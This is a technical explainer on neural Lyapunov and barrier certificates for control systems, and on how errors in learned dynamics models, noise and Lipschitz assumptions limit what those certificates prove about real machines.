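# Learning neural barrier and Lyapunov certificates together with learned dynamics

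## Lyapunov functions, barrier functions and learned models

In control theory, a certificate is a function of a system's state that proves something about the system's behavior by satisfying certain inequalities. A Lyapunov function proves that the system settles at a chosen target state, and a barrier function proves that it never enters an unsafe state. Checking the inequalities at every state in some region is enough to prove the property for every trajectory there, for all time, without solving the equations of motion.

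In the past decade, researchers have trained neural networks to serve as certificates and used verification software to check them. The check needs equations of motion, but many machines have no accurate ones because the friction, the payload or the airflow around a rotor is uncertain. Engineers then fit equations to recorded motion, often with a second neural network, and check the certificate against those. The check therefore applies to the fitted equations, which may differ from the machine's true dynamics.

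### State, input and closed loop

The state x is a list of numbers that, together with the input, determines how the system moves next. For a pendulum, it holds the angle and angular velocity. The input u is what the controller can set, such as a motor torque, and must lie in a set U of admissible values because real motors have limits. The true system follows dx/dt = f(x, u), and the learned model φ(x, u) approximates f. A controller π picks an input for each state. Substituting u = π(x) gives the closed loop, dx/dt = f(x, π(x)), where the starting state alone determines the whole trajectory.

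Much of the theory assumes control-affine dynamics, dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, where the drift f(x) is the motion under zero input and the input gain g(x) is the effect of one unit of input. The dynamics of robots and vehicles often have this form because forces enter Newton's equations linearly.

### Lyapunov functions and the region of attraction

Put the target at x = 0. A Lyapunov function V is a differentiable function with V(0) = 0 and V(x) > 0 at every other state, such that

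∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) < 0 for every x ≠ 0 in the region of interest.

The gradient ∇V is the vector of partial derivatives of V, and by the chain rule the left-hand side is dV/dt, the rate at which V changes as the system moves. In their survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) compare V to energy: a system that keeps losing it must eventually come to rest. The proof also shows that the state does not stray far before it settles, because a state that starts at a low value of V stays at low values.

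A common stronger form requires dV/dt ≤ −κV(x) for some κ > 0, which makes V shrink at least as fast as e^(−κt). In discrete time, where the system jumps from one state to the next, the counterpart is

V(x at step t+1) ≤ (1 − κ) V(x at step t), with 0 < κ < 1.

No gradient appears in the discrete version, so V may have kinks. That is convenient for neural networks, many of which are piecewise linear.

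The inequality seldom holds everywhere, so the checker tests it on a bounded region, usually a box. Passing this test does not guarantee that every trajectory starting in the box converges, because a trajectory can move to untested states outside the box while V decreases. For example, suppose V = x₁² + 100x₂² and the box contains the states where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1. V is 25.81 at (0.9, 0.5), inside the box, and 17.21 at (1.1, 0.4), outside it, so a system could move from the first state to the second with V falling all the way.

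The remedy is to use a sublevel set, the states where V(x) ≤ c, with c small enough that the whole set lies strictly inside the box. A trajectory that starts in this set cannot leave it, because V would have to rise above c, and V falls at every checked state except the target. The inequality therefore continues to hold along the trajectory, and V falls towards zero, which is possible only if x approaches the target. Every state in the sublevel set thus belongs to the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which trajectories converge to the target. In the example, c must be below 1 because the ellipse V = 1 touches the sides of the box, which limits the sublevel set to just under 8 per cent of the box's area. The true region of attraction may be much larger, and a better-shaped V would show more of it.

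Verifiers can use the same idea to save work. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on a program that computes guaranteed bounds on networks, requires V to decrease only at states in the box where V is below a threshold ρ. In discrete time, it also requires the next state to lie in the box, since a single step could jump over the edge. In continuous time, the sublevel set may touch the sides of the box, provided the motion there points inward. The continuous-time version also leaves out a small set around the target where V is below a second threshold. It therefore proves that trajectories enter that small set in finite time and stay there, which is slightly weaker than convergence to the target.

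### Barrier functions and forward invariance

A barrier function h marks out the set to be kept safe, with h(x) ≥ 0 inside and h(x) < 0 outside. (Some papers reverse the sign.) Its condition is

dh/dt = ∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x), with α > 0.

Suppose h is the distance in metres from a cart to a wall, the controller sets the cart's speed directly, and α is 0.5 per second. The cart's maximum approach speed is then 5 metres per second when it is 10 metres from the wall, 0.5 metres per second at 1 metre, and zero at the wall.

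To see why this suffices, multiply h by e^(αt). The product has the derivative e^(αt)(dh/dt + αh), which the condition makes non-negative, so the product never drops below its starting value. Hence

h(x(t)) ≥ e^(−αt) h(x(0)).

A positive number times a decaying exponential never reaches zero, so a trajectory that starts with h > 0 keeps h > 0 for as long as it runs. The set where h ≥ 0 is then forward invariant, meaning that no trajectory starting inside it leaves. Any strictly increasing function of h that is zero at h = 0 can replace αh, though *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control* (2026) notes that the linear choice is the most common.

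A trajectory can only leave the set through its boundary, so the condition looks stronger than it needs to be. A classical theorem by Mitio Nagumo, in the form control engineers use, shows that the set is forward invariant if and only if dh/dt ≥ 0 on the boundary h = 0. But a controller also needs a rule for the interior. Early versions required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which would forbid the cart from ever getting closer to the wall, even from a kilometre away. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, relaxed this to the condition above and proved that if a closed and bounded set is forward invariant, h satisfies the condition for some increasing function. If the motion on the boundary points strictly inward, a linear function is enough.

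The boundary version of the test can pass an unsafe system. Let h = x³ and dx/dt = −1. At the boundary point x = 0 the gradient of h vanishes, so dh/dt = −3x² is zero and the test succeeds, even though the state is leaving the safe set. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires ∇h to be non-zero wherever h = 0, and acknowledges that the 2016 paper had left this requirement unstated. The linear condition rules out this example without that requirement, because −3x² ≥ −αx³ fails for small positive x.

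The function h is negative outside the safe set. If the inequality also holds at states somewhat outside the set, dh/dt must be positive there, so a state that noise or a modelling error has pushed out moves back towards the set.

### Control versions

So far the controller was fixed. The control versions drop it and require only that some admissible input would do. V is a control Lyapunov function if, at every x ≠ 0,

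min over u in U of ∇V(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) < 0,

and h is a control barrier function if, at every state in a region containing the safe set,

max over u in U of ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −αh(x).

Any sufficiently smooth controller that always picks an input satisfying the barrier inequality keeps the system safe. In practice, a safety filter often chooses this input by solving a small quadratic program that changes a proposed input as little as possible. The expression in the barrier condition is linear in u, so when U is a box or another polytope, its maximum over U is reached at a corner, and Li and colleagues' verifier checks only the corners.

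Most of the difficulty comes from the input set U. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) points out that if inputs are unlimited and ∇h·g is never zero, every differentiable h is a control barrier function, because a large enough input can satisfy any inequality. Inputs must be limited for the definition to distinguish sets that a controller can keep the system inside from sets that it cannot.

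The ideas are old, and people found several of them more than once. Aleksandr Lyapunov introduced his functions in the 1890s. Zvi Artstein proved in 1983 that a smooth control Lyapunov function guarantees a stabilizing controller, but his proof gave no way to compute one. Sontag (1989) supplied the formula in *A 'universal' construction of Artstein's theorem on nonlinear stabilization*. For a single unlimited input, write a = ∇V·f and b = ∇V·g; then u = −(a + √(a² + b⁴))/b, with u = 0 where b = 0, gives dV/dt = −√(a² + b⁴), which is negative everywhere but at the target. On the safety side, Nagumo's 1942 paper was in German until Menner and Lavretsky (2024) translated it into English in *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*. Prajna and Jadbabaie (2004), in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, introduced barrier certificates as a way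 to prove safety without computing the set of reachable states. Their basic theorem uses a boundary condition with no requirement on the gradient, so as printed it fails to exclude the x³ example. Aaron Ames and co-authors introduced the modern control barrier function, with −αh on the right-hand side, in the 2010s.

### Why train a certificate

There is no general recipe for finding these functions. A cart whose speed the controller sets directly was an easy case. If the controller applies the brakes instead, its input changes the speed v, which in turn changes the distance d. Then d alone no longer works as a barrier function, because at high speed even full braking can't slow the approach in time. The function h = d − v²/(2a) works, where a is the strongest available deceleration. It subtracts the braking distance from d, and under full braking dh/dt is exactly zero. Finding this function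 took some physics, but for a car model with seven state variables, tyre friction and load shifting between the axles, nobody can write one down by inspection.

Systematic methods cover special cases. For a stable linear closed loop, V = xᵀPx works, and standard software computes P. For polynomial dynamics, sum-of-squares programming searches for a polynomial certificate by writing each required inequality as a sum of squared polynomials, which cannot be negative. Prajna and Jadbabaie, who used this method, concede that constructing barrier certificates is "generally not easy" and that even checking a given one is hard. According to Dawson and colleagues, the computation required grows steeply with the degree of the polynomials, and the problem is no longer convex when the controller is also unknown. On the seven-variable car, the method failed numerically even after they approximated the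 dynamics by polynomials. Other methods lay a grid over the state space, and the number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

A neural certificate replaces the fixed formula with a neural network whose weights are adjustable. The user draws sample states, computes how badly the current network violates the inequalities at each, and adjusts the weights to reduce the average violation. The user doesn't have to guess the certificate's shape in advance, and the dynamics need not be polynomial. This method produced a working controller for the seven-variable car in simulation.

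Training produces a candidate certificate, which remains unproven for the dynamics it was trained on until a verifier has covered every state in the region. A candidate with no violations at the sampled states may still have violations between them, and the gaps are larger than the sample counts suggest. In one of the survey's examples, Dawson and colleagues use 100,000 sampled states to train a barrier function for a spacecraft that holds its position near another. The state has six dimensions, so a regular grid with that many points would have fewer than seven along each axis. Plots of well-behaved trajectories also leave states unchecked.

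### The model error in one line

Suppose the verifier succeeds, on the learned model. For the true system, at any state x and input u,

∇V(x)·f(x, u) = ∇V(x)·φ(x, u) + ∇V(x)·(f(x, u) − φ(x, u)).

The rate of change of V along the true system f equals its rate along the learned model φ plus the gradient of V times the model error, f − φ. A verifier can bound the first term because φ is an explicit formula, but it can't bound the second because f is unknown. The plain Lyapunov condition only requires V to decrease along the learned model, however slightly, so an arbitrarily small model error in the wrong direction can make V rise along the true system.

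If the size of f − φ never exceeds an error bound ε in the region, the size of the second term is at most ‖∇V(x)‖ε. A certificate with a margin larger than that still holds for the true system. Scaling V down to shrink its gradient does not help, because the decrease along the learned model shrinks by the same factor. An error that runs along a level set of V is harmless, but ε bounds only the error's size, so the proof has to assume the worst direction.

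The same holds for h, where Dawson and colleagues split the error into a drift part and an input part. With Δf the error in the drift and Δg the error in the gain, the extra term is ∇h·Δf + (∇h·Δg)u. The second part grows with the input, so the model is least accurate in predicting the effect of the strong corrections that a safety filter makes near the boundary. Several groups have trained a further model to predict the extra term from data, in one case for a simulated walking robot with 14 state variables. This can make the term much smaller, but the learned correction has its own error, which still needs a bound.

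A system with a single state variable is enough to show all of this in numbers:

- learned model: dx/dt = x + u
- true system: dx/dt = x + 0.2 + 0.9u
- input limit: |u| ≤ 1
- error bounds: 0.2 on the drift, 0.1 on the input gain

The target is x = 0. With no input, a state of the learned model doubles its distance from zero about every 0.7 units of time, so the controller has to use a limited input to counteract a drift that grows with distance from zero. The model error is 0.2 − 0.1u, so the second term of the formula becomes V′(x)(0.2 − 0.1u), where V′ is the derivative of V.

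The engineer in this example knows the learned model, the input limit and the two bounds, but not the second line of the list. This information is consistent with every system whose drift stays within 0.2 of x and whose gain lies between 0.9 and 1.1. A proof about the real system has to cover this entire uncertainty set. The true system happens to lie at the edge of both bounds, with its drift off by 0.2 and its gain by 0.1.

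## Fitting a dynamics model and bounding its error

The engineer in the example already has two error bounds, but for a real machine someone has to derive them from recorded motion and whatever physics is certain. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "indirect approach" for fitting a model and then analysing it. Direct methods go from the data to the certificate without a model. The survey criticises the indirect approach because the mismatch between model and system "remains difficult to quantify". Much of the difficulty is that no finite set of measurements can bound the steepness of the true dynamics from above.

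### What to record

A sample consists of a state, the input applied there, and the system's response. The response is the derivative dx/dt in continuous time and the next state in discrete time. Sensors seldom measure every derivative, so engineers often compute derivatives from successive states, which magnifies the measurement error. Suppose each recorded state is within q of the true one, two readings are τ apart in time, and the second derivative of x never exceeds L in size. The change between the readings, divided by τ, then misses the derivative at the first reading by at most

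2q/τ + Lτ/2.

With q = 0.001 and L = 1, readings 0.01 apart can give a derivative that is off by 0.205, about as much as the drift error in the example. The worst-case error is smallest, at 0.063, when the readings are 0.063 apart. *Neural Barriers* (2026) derives a bound of the same form for a learned correction term, and adds a term because the controller computes the correction at an estimated state. The q in that paper holds only with a chosen probability, so the final bound does too.

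A discrete-time model avoids the division by τ, but it describes the system only at the sampling instants.

### Choosing a model

The most general choice is a neural network that takes x and u and returns dx/dt. The user trains it to minimize the average squared difference between its output and the recorded derivatives. The review *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) presents such networks as an option when prior knowledge is limited. It attributes their popularity to the fact that a large enough network can approximate any continuous function. It also covers variants that build in physical laws or cap the network's Lipschitz constant.

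Some of the equations are often known. Newton's laws describe a drone's rigid-body motion well, for example, but the forces from the air around it are uncertain. The engineer can keep the known equations and train a network only on the remainder. If the known part in the running example is x + u, the network has to learn 0.2 − 0.1u.

A dictionary model makes the stronger assumption that f is a weighted sum of functions the engineer lists, with only the weights unknown. For a pendulum, the engineer might list the angular velocity, the sine of the angle and the torque, because these could appear in the equations.

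### Why a small average error is not enough

Suppose a model's error is 1 inside one cube and zero everywhere else, and the cube is a tenth as wide as the region in each direction. In six dimensions the cube takes up a millionth of the volume, so the mean squared error is one millionth. A test set of 10,000 random states misses the cube 99 per cent of the time. But the certificate's inequality may fail inside the cube, and if the cube surrounds the target, the controller will steer every trajectory into it.

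A larger test set reduces the volume where large model errors could go undetected, but it cannot rule them out. If N random test states all have errors below some level, then with 99.9 per cent confidence the error exceeds that level on at most 6.9/N of the volume. With a million test states in six dimensions, the error could still exceed that level throughout a cube about a seventh as wide as the region.

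Extending a result from sampled states to every state requires an assumption about how fast the relevant quantities can change between samples. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) tests a Lyapunov inequality at random states and splits the remaining uncertainty into a statistical part, which shrinks as 1/√N for N samples, and a geometric part, which is a Lipschitz constant times the distance to the nearest sample. In six dimensions, halving that distance takes 64 times as many samples.

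### The covering bound

A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two inputs. Write K_f for the constant of the true system and K_φ for that of the learned model. Let δ be the largest distance from any point of the region to its nearest sample, and α the worst model error at any sample. (This α has nothing to do with the α in the barrier condition.)

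Take any point (x, u) in the region and let (y, v) be its nearest sample. Adding and subtracting the values at the sample gives

f(x, u) − φ(x, u) = [f(x, u) − f(y, v)] + [f(y, v) − φ(y, v)] + [φ(y, v) − φ(x, u)].

Between the two points the true system changes by at most K_f δ and the model by at most K_φ δ. At the sample itself they differ by at most α. Hence, at every point of the region,

‖f(x, u) − φ(x, u)‖ ≤ (K_f + K_φ)δ + α.

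*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (Zhou, De Sterck and colleagues, 2022) used this bound to show that a certificate for a learned model also holds for the system it approximates. The samples used to set α and δ can come from a large test set instead of the training data, provided they cover the region.

In the running example, let x and u both range from −1 to 1. Then K_f is √(1² + 0.9²), about 1.35, and K_φ is √2, about 1.41. The largest error at any sample is about 0.3, near u = −1. With δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.328, close to the true maximum of 0.3.

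The bound uses the sum K_f + K_φ, which allows for f and φ changing in opposite directions between samples. That sum is 2.76, but here both functions rise with x and u, and their difference has a Lipschitz constant of only 0.1. Limiting the contribution from the gaps between samples to 0.01 takes about 153,000 grid points using the sum, but only 225 if an engineer can justify using 0.1. This is the main reason to learn a correction to known equations. If the known part accounts for the steep slopes in f, the only Lipschitz constants that matter are those of the remainder and the network that fits it.

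### How many samples

Divide a cube of side 2 into equal cells and put one sample at the centre of each. In d dimensions the corner of a cell with side s is s√d/2 from its centre, so a covering distance of δ requires √d/δ cells along each axis. The dimension d counts inputs as well as state variables. For δ = 0.01:

| States plus inputs | Points per axis | Samples | Time at 1,000 samples a second |
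|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 142 | about 20,000 | 20 seconds |
| 3 | 174 | about 5 million | 1.5 hours |
| 4 | 200 | 1.6 billion | 19 days |
| 6 | 245 | about 2 × 10¹⁴ | 6,900 years |

A pendulum with one motor has three dimensions, and a robot arm with two joints and two motors has six. In any layout, balls of radius 0.01 around the samples must together have at least the cube's volume, which takes at least 1.9 million samples in three dimensions and 10¹³ in six. Random sampling needs even more because it leaves larger gaps than a grid does. Zhou and colleagues drew 9 million samples for a system with two state variables and no input.

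The times in the table also apply only if the machine can start in any state on demand, as a simulator can. A real machine has to travel to each state, and the states near the edge of the safe set are dangerous to visit.

Even δ = 0.01 may be too coarse, because it gives an error of 1 when K_f + K_φ = 100. The designer has some influence over K_φ, because software can compute an upper bound on it from the network's weights. But *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) points out that a deeper or wider network may lower α but raise K_φ. Zhou and colleagues prove that some network has both a small error and a Lipschitz constant close to the true system's, but training isn't guaranteed to find it.

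### Where K_f could come from

Physics is the safest source of a bound on K_f. The angular acceleration of a pendulum is (g/ℓ) sin θ + u/(mℓ²), minus a small damping term, where ℓ is the rod's length, m the mass and u the torque. If the rod is at least 1.8 metres long and the mass at least 0.09 kilograms, the slope is at most 5.5 with respect to the angle and 3.4 with respect to the torque, so K_f is at most about 6.5. But an engineer who knows this much nearly has the equations already, and could use a dictionary instead. In their experiments, Zhou and colleagues computed K_f from the true equations, which a user of the method would not have.

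Estimating K_f from the data as the steepest slope between any two samples can make the error bound too small, because without noise this estimate never exceeds the true constant and may fall below it. Suppose samples lie 0.02 apart on a line and f is zero at all of them, but between two neighbours it rises to 0.5 and falls back, perhaps because a gear tooth engages there. The estimated constant is zero, a model that predicts zero everywhere has α = 0, and the covering bound is therefore zero, although the actual error reaches 0.5. With the correct constant, K_f = 50, the bound is 50 × 0.01 = 0.5, which equals the largest actual error.

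More elaborate estimators have the same problem. *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) explains that the constant is a supremum over the whole space, so incomplete sampling can give a lower confidence bound but not an upper one. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) analyses a standard estimator that returns the smallest constant consistent with the data. That is reasonable for prediction, but a safety proof requires an upper bound. *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation* (2019) calculates how many random samples are needed to overestimate the constant; its worst case is a function that reaches its steepest slope at a single point. Estimation also gets harder as the dimension grows, according to *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017). Random points in a high-dimensional cube lie far apart, so the slopes between them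 average out steep patches.

Noise can also make the estimate too high, because two close samples with different noise look like a steep slope. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) corrects for bounded noise in both the recorded states and the responses. Its guarantee is probabilistic and limits how often new data would contradict the estimate, so the estimate could again be too low for a steep region with few samples. Engineers can multiply an estimate by a safety factor, but they have to use judgement to choose its size.

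Ataei, Dhiman and Khojasteh (2025) also assume known Lipschitz constants. In *Worst-Case Distance-Aware Error Bounds for Neural Networks*, they build networks with a more refined error bound. The bound grows with the distance to the nearest training sample, so it is tight where data are dense. Their previous method was also meant to give worst-case bounds, but in tests the error exceeded them up to 8.2 per cent of the time. The new method removed those violations. They attribute the previous method's weakness to the lack of a principled way to divide the Lipschitz constant among the parts of the network.

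### How noise enters

So far α was the true model error at the samples, but noisy measurements give only an approximation of it. If each measured derivative is within η of the true one, the true error at a sample can exceed the measured error by up to η, so the safe value of α is the largest measured error plus η. Leaving η out is risky with neural networks because a flexible network can fit the noise, so that its measured error drops to zero while its true error can still be as large as η. If the recorded states are also off by up to q, α grows by a further K_f q, because each derivative was measured at a slightly different state from the recorded one.

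Extra samples reduce δ but not η. Averaging repeated measurements at one point reduces random noise, though the result holds only with some confidence. Gaussian noise has no upper limit. To be 99 per cent sure that none of 5 million noise values exceeds η, the engineer has to set η at about six standard deviations.

### A certificate built on the covering bound

*Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applies the bound to lines of vehicles, drone formations and small power grids. The goal is string stability, meaning that a disturbance does not grow as it passes from one vehicle to the next. In discrete time, each vehicle has one neural network that predicts its next state from its current state, its neighbours' states and the disturbance, and another that serves as its Lyapunov function. The next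 value of this function must be at most a weighted sum of the current Lyapunov values of the vehicle and its neighbours, plus a multiple of the disturbance. The weights must add up to less than 1.

The error bound comes from a rectangular grid with steps Δ = (Δ₁, …, Δ_m):

ε = (largest error on the grid) + ½(K_f + K_φ)‖Δ‖.

‖Δ‖ is the diagonal of a grid cell, so this is the covering bound with δ = ½‖Δ‖. If a controller with Lipschitz constant K_π sets the inputs, the second term is multiplied by 1 + K_π, because the input also changes between grid points. The verifier then checks the Lyapunov inequality on the learned model with a margin for ε. Software computes K_φ, while K_f is "assumed known a priori" from physics.

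All the experiments are simulations. Training started from 30,000 state pairs, used networks with 64 units per hidden layer, and ended after two rounds of counterexamples for the vehicles, three for the drones and six for the power grid. The method certified a line of 50 vehicles in 1,108 seconds by checking only one vehicle from each group of interchangeable ones. Training and checking all 50 exceeded the four-hour limit. Another test subjected the controllers to a slow oscillation in speed of 7 metres per second. With the original controller, the oscillation grew by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. The factor was 1.12 with an earlier certificate method and 0.993 with the certified controller.

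The paper doesn't give the grid steps, the error on the grid or the Lipschitz constants for these experiments, so a reader can't compute ε or judge whether the margin was large enough. The grid would have to be large, because for a vehicle that follows another it has at least five dimensions, covering the spacing and speed of both vehicles and at least one disturbance. A grid of 30,000 points, the size of the training set, would have fewer than eight points per axis. On a cube of side 2, δ would be about 0.28, and the bound would exceed 0.5 even if K_f + K_φ were only 2. The simulations are good evidence that the controllers damp the disturbances the team tried, but extending the certificate from the learned model to the true system under every disturbance requires the missing values.

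### What Gaussian-process bounds assume

Gaussian-process regression predicts f at a new state as a weighted combination of the measured values. The weights come from a kernel, which scores how closely the values at two states are related. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the engineer knows a suitable kernel, the type of noise, and a limit B on the complexity of f as the kernel measures it. Under these assumptions, its error bound holds at all states at once with, say, 99 per cent probability. The proof also lays a grid over the region but requires no measurements at the grid points. For Gaussian or bounded noise, the bound depends on the number of grid points only through a logarithm, so going from 5 million points to 2 × 10¹⁴ raises a factor in the noise term from about 6.6 to 8.8. If the engineer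 knows only a limit on the variance of the noise, that factor grows with the square root of the number of grid points. The other term in the bound is B times a measure of how far the data leave f undetermined, and it still shrinks only where there are data. B has the same weakness as K_f, because it is a property of the unknown function that the engineer has to get from a source other than the measurements.

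### Dictionaries

A dictionary avoids the sample counts by assuming the form of the equations. Let Z(x, u) be a column of s known functions, and suppose that f(x, u) = A Z(x, u) for some unknown matrix A. Hu, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Learning Neural Controllers for Nonlinear Systems from Data*, start from this assumption. Put the N measured derivatives side by side in a matrix X₁, and the corresponding columns Z(x, u) in a matrix Z₀. Without noise,

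X₁ = A Z₀.

If Z₀ has full row rank, meaning that no function in the dictionary is a weighted sum of the others on the sampled data, then it has a right inverse Z₀† with Z₀Z₀† equal to the identity. Multiplying both sides by it gives

A = X₁ Z₀†,

which is exact. Full row rank takes at least s samples, and any s samples with independent columns are enough. For the running example, take Z = (1, x, u) and measure at (x, u) = (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The derivatives are 0.2, 1.2 and 1.1, so the weights are 0.2, 1 and 0.9. Three samples recover the true system everywhere, even outside the region where the engineer took them. The covering bound left an error of 0.328 after 20,000. Hu and colleagues used between 50 and 300 samples for systems with two or three state variables.

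When the measurements are noisy, a set of matrices fits the data instead of a single one. If each measured derivative is off by at most η, this uncertainty set contains every matrix whose predictions are within η of all N measurements. In the three-sample example with η = 0.05, the prediction is off by at most 0.05 at the samples but can be off by 0.25 at the corner (−1, −1), which is far from all three. Additional samples, especially near the corners, can shrink the set but never enlarge it.

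Hu and colleagues use a coarser description that is easier to build into a Lyapunov inequality. They collect the noise in a matrix D, so that A = (X₁ − D)Z₀†, and bound the size of D as a whole by √(nN)η, where n is the number of state variables. The model error is then at most

ε(x, u) = √(nN) η ‖Z₀†Z(x, u)‖,

which gives 0.29 at the same corner. Because √N grows with the number of samples, they note that more data make their condition harder to satisfy, although they still certified a simulated pendulum with 1,000 samples. For randomly drawn samples Z₀† shrinks roughly as 1/√N, which should offset most of that growth. Even so, this bound levels off as data accumulate, while the sample-by-sample set keeps shrinking.

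Extra functions in the dictionary do no harm in the noise-free case, because their weights are zero. A missing function is more serious. If the dictionary for the running example contains only x and u, a least-squares fit on a symmetric grid gives x + 0.9u, which is wrong by 0.2 everywhere. An engineer with accurate sensors would notice this constant discrepancy, but if the noise bound is 0.2 or more, the wrong model passes every test, and the uncertainty set built from this dictionary does not contain the true system.

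## Control-affine models and the barrier quadratic program

A safety filter uses the learned model while the machine is running, often a hundred times a second, so each computation has to be quick. At every step a controller, which may be a person, a planner or another neural network, proposes an input u_p. The filter then solves

minimize ‖u − u_p‖² over u in U, subject to ∇h(x)·φ(x, u) ≥ −αh(x).

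The state x is known at that moment, so u is the only unknown. Suppose the learned model is control-affine, φ(x, u) = f̂(x) + ĝ(x)u, with hats marking learned functions. The constraint becomes

∇h(x)·f̂(x) + ∇h(x)·ĝ(x)u ≥ −αh(x).

The left-hand side is a constant plus a linear term in u, so the inputs that satisfy it form a half-space. Finding the point nearest to u_p in a half-space cut off by a box is a quadratic program, which, as *ORN-CBF* (2025) notes, modern solvers can repeat at a high rate even on weak hardware. Without input limits there is a formula. With c = ∇h·f̂ + αh and d = ∇h·ĝ, the filter passes u_p unchanged if c + d·u_p ≥ 0, and otherwise returns

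u = u_p − (c + d·u_p)d/‖d‖².

The correction involves division by ‖d‖², so it is large and sensitive to errors in d wherever the input has little effect on h. Ames and colleagues also add a Lyapunov inequality to the same program but allow it to be violated at a penalty, so that the system moves toward its target except where that would be unsafe.

If φ depends on u in any other way, the constraint is nonlinear for some h, and the safe inputs may not form a connected set. Suppose dx/dt = x − 2u², h = 1 − x² and α = 1. At x = 0.9, the safe inputs are those above 0.63 and those below −0.63. Sometimes a change of input variable makes the model linear in the input. A propeller's thrust grows with the square of its speed, so a drone model that is nonlinear in rotor speed can be linear in thrust.

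### The filter in the running example

Take h = 1 − x² again, so that the safe set is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1, with α = 1. At x = 0.9 the gradient of h is −1.8 and h is 0.19. On the learned model dx/dt = x + u, the condition is

−1.8(0.9 + u) ≥ −0.19, which means u ≤ −0.794.

If the controller proposes u = 0, the filter returns −0.794, and the learned model predicts that x rises at a rate of 0.106. The true system rises at 0.9 + 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.794 = 0.385, more than three times the maximum rate under the condition. If the controller keeps proposing 0, the true state leaves the safe set after 0.29 units of time. Just outside the set, the filter would need an input below −1, so the program has no solution.

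At x = 0.9, no admissible input can keep the true system in the safe set. Even under full input, u = −1, x changes at rate x − 0.7, so it keeps increasing once it exceeds 0.7. At x = 0.7 the filter still accepts any input up to −0.34, because full input can hold the learned model anywhere up to x = 1. So h is a control barrier function on the safe set for the learned model but not for the true system. A robust version of the program adds a margin for model error, but no margin can keep the true system safe if it starts above 0.7.

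### Building a control-affine network

To make a neural model control-affine, the designer feeds the network only the state. For n state variables and m control inputs, the network outputs n numbers for the drift and nm for the gain matrix. The model then multiplies the matrix by the control vector u and adds the drift. A robot with six state variables and four control inputs needs 6 + 24 = 30 network outputs.

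Hu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *SSP*, train a model of this form for a surgical robot. Their model is a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network supplies the right-hand side and a solver integrates it. Training compares predicted states with recorded ones, which avoids estimating derivatives from noisy readings. Their filter has a second barrier function that keeps the instrument within a set distance of the nearest state in the training demonstrations, because the model may be wrong farther away. This barrier restricts only the state, so the filter can still choose an input that no demonstrator tried at nearby states, and the model's prediction for that input may be badly wrong.

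### Telling the drift from the gain

Suppose that all the data for the running example come from a controller that sets u = −2x. The recorded derivatives are then 0.2 − 0.8x, and every model of the form

dx/dt = 0.2 + (2β − 0.8)x + βu

fits them exactly, whatever the value of β. The true value is 0.9. With β = 0 the input has no effect, and with β = −1 it works backwards.

At x = 0.5, a state the data cover, the model with β = −1 predicts that x moves inward under every admissible input, so the filter allows u = 1. The true system then moves outward at 1.6, but the condition permits only 0.75. More data from the same controller would not help, and a test set from that controller would show zero error. The covering bound reveals the problem because it measures distances in state and input together. The point (0.5, 1) is 0.89 from the nearest sample, which gives an error bound of 3.9, and the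 actual error is 3.8.

The theory is complete for discrete-time linear systems. *Formulas for Data-driven Control* (2019) requires the matrix of recorded inputs and states to have rank n + m, which sufficiently varied ("persistently exciting") inputs guarantee. Data from a fixed linear feedback have rank at most n. According to *Synthesizing Safety Controllers for Uncertain Linear Systems* (2022), the set of systems that could have produced the data is unbounded without such variation, as it is for β here. *A Versatile Framework for Data-Driven Control of Nonlinear Systems* (2024) proves that if the data do not determine how the system behaves under a given controller, the controller fails on some other system that fits the data equally well. *Unidentifiability of System Dynamics* (2023) covers another source of the problem, inputs that always move together. For example, if two motors always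 receive the same voltage, the data show only their combined effect.

A neural model has no simple rank test, so the engineer has to vary the input around every state that matters. Expert demonstrations are a risky source of training data because the expert's input depends largely on the state and so varies little at any given state.

A wrong sign in the gain can also reverse the filter's correction. If the learned model were dx/dt = x − u, the filter at x = 0.9 would require u ≥ 0.794, and the true system would move outward at 1.81. The error bounds in the example exclude this because they put the gain between 0.9 and 1.1.

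### Learning only the corrections

The filter uses the model only to compute dh/dt, which is a single number. Taylor, Singletary and colleagues (2019), in *Learning for Safety-Critical Control with Control Barrier Functions*, therefore kept an approximate physics model and learned only the difference between the true dh/dt and the model's. This difference is b(x) + a(x)·u, where b = ∇h·(f − f̂) and a = ∇h·(g − ĝ). That leaves 1 + m functions to learn, so the robot above needs five outputs instead of 30. In the running example, b = −0.4x and a = 0.2x.

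They tested the method on a Segway with four state variables and one input. In simulation, with the mass and electrical parameters wrong by up to 15 per cent, h fell below zero twice under the uncorrected filter. They then ran ten experiments, retraining on all the data after each one and giving the learned correction more weight each time. Repetition matters because each new controller takes the Segway to states that the earlier data do not cover. After the tenth experiment, h stayed above zero. On a physical Segway, data from three runs were enough to keep h above zero on a speed profile that had previously pushed it below. The follow-up paper, *A Control Barrier Perspective on Episodic Learning via Projection-to-State Safety* (2020), showed that the set that the controller keeps safe gets closer to the intended one as the error in dh/dt shrinks.

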